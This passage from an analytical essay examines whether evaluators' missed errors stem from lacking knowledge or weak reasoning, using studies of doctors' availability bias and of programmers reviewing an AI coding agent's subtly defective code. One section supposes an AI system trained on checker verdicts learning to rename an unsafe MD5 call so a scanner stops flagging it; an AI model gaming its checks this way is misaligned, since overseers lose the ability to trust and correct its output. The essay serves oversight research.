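One experiment with doctors came close to separating the two. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, studied availability bias, the tendency to choose a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, for instance after a recent case. Earlier courses on such biases had made doctors more aware of them but had mostly failed to reduce errors. The researchers taught doctors about diseases instead.

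Researchers randomly assigned 91 residents in Brazil to spend two hours on written cases of either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. For each case, the residents listed the evidence for and against several diagnoses, picked out the findings that distinguished them, and compared their answers with those of experts. A week later, each resident read a case of either hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, and then diagnosed six new patients. Three looked like they had hepatitis and three looked like they had inflammatory bowel disease, but all six had something else.

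This table regroups the published scores by whether residents had practised on the relevant diseases. A score of 1 would mean every diagnosis was right, and partly correct diagnoses earned half a point.

| | Practised on these diseases | Practised on the other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Had just read a look-alike case | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Had not just read one | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Residents who had just read a look-alike case did much better if they had practised on the relevant diseases. Without such a case, practice on those diseases made little difference, and that difference could be due to chance. Everyone had practised the same careful method of comparing diagnoses, so a general habit of reflection can't explain why only some residents resisted the bias. Those residents could have learned to compare alternatives only when they saw a particular problem, such as jaundice, but a habit that narrow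 is hard to tell apart from knowledge of jaundice.

The look-alike case misled people, but much less when they knew the diseases better. An investigator who saw only the wrong diagnoses would probably have attributed them to biased reasoning, which would be only partly right. The retrospective counts that attribute so few diagnostic errors to faulty knowledge may therefore include many errors that more knowledge would have prevented.

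Under the definition, though, this informative experiment doesn't identify a cause. If we treat the scores as rough shares of correct diagnoses, the exercise would have prevented at least (0.40 − 0.24) / 0.76, or about 21%, of the errors after a look-alike case, well short of a 50% threshold. Calling in a specialist might easily meet that threshold but reveal much less about why the residents went wrong, so the most useful fix to test can be one that is too weak to adopt.

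In their other experiment that year, with 62 Dutch residents, Mamede and colleagues measured knowledge instead of teaching it. Residents had two seconds per finding to decide whether it belonged to a disease. The half who did better on the distinguishing findings averaged 0.35 biased diagnoses across four cases, compared with 0.97 for the other half. Both halves spent about 80 seconds on each of those cases, so the better-informed residents don't seem to have resisted the bias by thinking longer.

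This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't assign the knowledge, so the two halves may have differed in other ways. The look-alike cases also didn't clearly increase errors among the residents as a whole, and Staal and colleagues didn't reproduce the bias in their own experiment. The Brazilian result is stronger evidence, but it also needs to be repeated with other diseases.

### Following the review step by step

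Researchers can also learn about a miss by recording what the evaluator did. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each use an AI coding agent on six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the test that participants had to run. The researchers had told participants that this test covered only basic functions.

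In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges and refunds, but the code ignored refunds. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

The researchers traced 71 attempts at tasks with hidden defects, using messages to the agent, code runs, edits and, where these were unclear, first-person video. In 65 attempts the programmer did some checking beyond the required test. In 40 they checked something relevant to the task's requirements, in 35 they produced evidence that revealed the defect, and in 30 they recognised it. They resolved the defect in 26 of those 30. Two more attempts succeeded by another route, for a total of 28.

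The last column of this table suggests a fix for each stopping point. The study itself tested none of them.

| Where the attempt ended | Attempts | A fix worth testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required test | 6 | Require one further check |
| Made only general checks | 23 | Ask for a test of each requirement |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 | List the requirements that remain untested |
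| Produced revealing evidence but misread it | 5 | Write down the expected result before running the test |
| Recognised the defect but didn't resolve it | 4 | Help with the repair |
| Resolved the defect | 28 | – |

Four programmers recognised the defect, which leaves 39 misses. A rule that everyone must make an extra check would target only six of those misses. In 23 others, the programmer had already made extra checks that were too general to help, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. Someone who knew only the number of misses couldn't have known this.

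A lack of time may not explain the missed defects. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the attempts they resolved and 5.8 on those they didn't, but nobody assigned those times. Finding a defect may have made the session longer, because the programmer then had to repair it and test the repair. The averages for particular tasks also don't fit a simple explanation based on rushing. Programmers resolved nine of 12 defects on the refund task in about six minutes, but only one of 12 on a task about merging overlapping classes, where they spent nearly nine minutes.

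Tracing also helps to show how an improvement came about. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks (about 92% in the first round and 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect in 54% of attempts, up from 31%. The feedback may have helped them to check better rather than more often. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

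A trace can narrow the question from a whole review to one step of it, but it doesn't settle whether the failure at that step was one of knowledge or reasoning. A programmer who never tested a refund may not have known how to design a good test, or may have known but not thought of it, and the log would be the same in both cases. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that they observed behaviour, not thought, and two coders agreed on only 75% of the actions in a sample. They also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished good oversight from bad.

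### New tasks, new evaluators and errors that adapt

Teams mostly want to catch future errors, so they need to know whether a fix will work on new cases. Suppose two teams each find that a card reading "MD5 is unsafe for passwords" would have prevented most of their MD5 misses. The first team's reviewers didn't know this, while the second team's knew it well and the card worked by reminding them to check how the code hashed passwords. Next month, a programmer hashes passwords with SHA-1, which is also far too fast to be safe for this. The first team's reviewers approve the code because SHA-1 isn't on the card, but the second team's reviewers object. Under the definition, both teams' earlier misses had the same cause, so it gave no reason to expect different results.

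Mamede and colleagues thought that resistance to bias depended on knowing particular diseases, so they predicted that practice on jaundice in their exercise would help with jaundice but not with diarrhoea. The results fit this prediction. A hospital that knew only that the exercise reduced errors might have bought one session and expected it to protect its doctors from availability bias in general.

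The same problem arises with fixes that may wear off. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because only six people were in the second situation. But if an obvious failure works by making people suspicious, and one success is enough to reassure them, a warning at the start of the week would do little to help an evaluator on the fiftieth review.

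Prediction is hardest when developers train an AI system on the verdicts of the people who check it. Suppose a scanner would have caught 80 of last year's 100 misses. The developers install it and train the system on the new, scanner-assisted verdicts, and the system stops producing code that sets off the scanner. It may have learned to store passwords safely, or it may have learned to write out the MD5 calculation under another name, which the scanner doesn't recognise. Alerts would fall either way, and the 80% figure can't show which happened because it is based on errors the system made before the training.

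Bowkis and colleagues warn that this kind of pressure could make errors harder to spot over time. Knowing something about the evaluator's methods would help a team predict where those errors will occur. If reviewers mostly rerun the supplied example, the surviving defects will probably involve requirements that the example doesn't test. This prediction could hold as long as the reviewers keep that habit, even as the errors change. A list of the easiest fixes for old errors gives a team no basis for such a prediction.

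The prediction is hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when nobody can judge an AI agent's results on the real task, nobody can directly measure whether its training has carried over to that task. The same applies to a fix for the agent's evaluators. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experimenting on work that experts can judge and non-experts can't, so that researchers know the right answers. A team could test its fixes on such work after each round of training, but the results would cover only errors that some expert can recognise.

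### Reading the pattern of responses

The best reply to the aspirin objection is to test more than one treatment. If a patient's chest pain eases with an antacid but not with nitroglycerin, a standard drug for angina, a doctor has some reason to suspect heartburn while waiting for proper tests. Lacasse and Leo object to inferring a cause from one successful treatment, and part of their evidence against the serotonin theory comes from how patients responded to other treatments. They cite trials in which two antidepressants with no significant effect on serotonin worked as well as SSRIs, and others in which large increases in serotonin did not relieve depression.

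A team could do the same with narrow interventions. Suppose it tests three on reviewers who would otherwise miss the MD5 flaw. One is a sheet of thirty security facts, including the one about MD5, which reviewers read beforehand. Another is a pointer, which asks them to read a particular function closely without suggesting that anything is wrong with it. The last is ten more minutes with no reference material. (The pointer relies on hindsight, so it can't be a fix, but it can still serve as a test.) In an idealised world, four kinds of reviewer would respond like this:

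| Reviewer | Fact sheet | Pointer | Ten more minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the rule and can't work it out | Catch | Miss | Miss |
| Knows the rule but didn't think of it | Catch | Catch | Miss |
| Skimmed past the line | Miss | Catch | Catch |
| Can work out the danger, like Carl, but stopped too soon | Catch | Miss | Catch |

The fact sheet alone would do little to distinguish the four kinds of reviewer, since it works for three of them. Each kind has a different pattern of results across all three interventions.

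If these were the only kinds of evaluator, the team would need to test each person only once. Suppose it gives each intervention to a separate random group, and the catch rates are 80% with the fact sheet, 50% with the pointer and 30% with more time. The fact sheet fails only for those who skimmed, so they make up 20%. The pointer works for those who skimmed and those who didn't think of the rule, so the latter make up 30%. More time works for those who skimmed and those like Carl, so the latter make up 10%. The remaining 40% never learned the rule.

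Other mixtures of reviewers give the same totals. Perhaps 30% would catch the error with any of the three interventions, 20% with either the fact sheet or the pointer, 30% with the fact sheet only, and 20% with none. The catch rates are again 80%, 50% and 30%, but nobody fits the pattern for skimming. To rule this out, the team would need to know how the same reviewer responds to each intervention. People remember the code they have read, so the team would have to give each reviewer several similar errors and assume that the reviewer misses them all for similar reasons.

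An experimenter can run a language model on the same item many times under each condition and obtain the whole pattern. But *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* cautions that a consistent pattern of behaviour doesn't identify the internal mechanism behind it. A model that catches the flaw only with the fact sheet may never have learned about MD5 in training, or it may have learned about it but fail to retrieve that knowledge unless the prompt contains similar words. More interventions, such as asking the model directly whether MD5 is safe for passwords, could separate these possibilities, but there will usually be another explanation left to test.

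The pattern of responses partly restores the distinction between missing knowledge and weak reasoning, and it works best for evaluators who respond to only one kind of help. If a reviewer catches an error when given a fact but not when given plenty of time to think, "knowledge deficit" is a fair description with a testable meaning. If extra thinking time is enough and more facts don't help, "reasoning limit" is also fair. Carl responds to both, so no further experiment will show which one he lacked. The results from the residents in Brazil suggest that many real errors may be like his, with misleading cases causing errors mainly when the evaluator has limited knowledge.

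The labels also depend on how much help the experimenter offers. In the earlier idealisation, an evaluator misses an error when it is more steps away than they take. Suppose a reviewer takes two steps, the error is seven steps away, and ten more minutes allows two more steps. The reviewer will still miss the error and will seem to lack knowledge, though they may work it out if given a whole afternoon. So "lacked the knowledge" has to mean something like "couldn't have worked it out in the time we were willing to allow", and even this label depends on how much time the reviewer would need.

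A team can stop testing for the cheapest sufficient fix once one fix works and every cheaper one has failed. To learn about the evaluator, it also has to test more expensive fixes, keep the results of failed fixes, and include some interventions, like the pointer, that it would never adopt.
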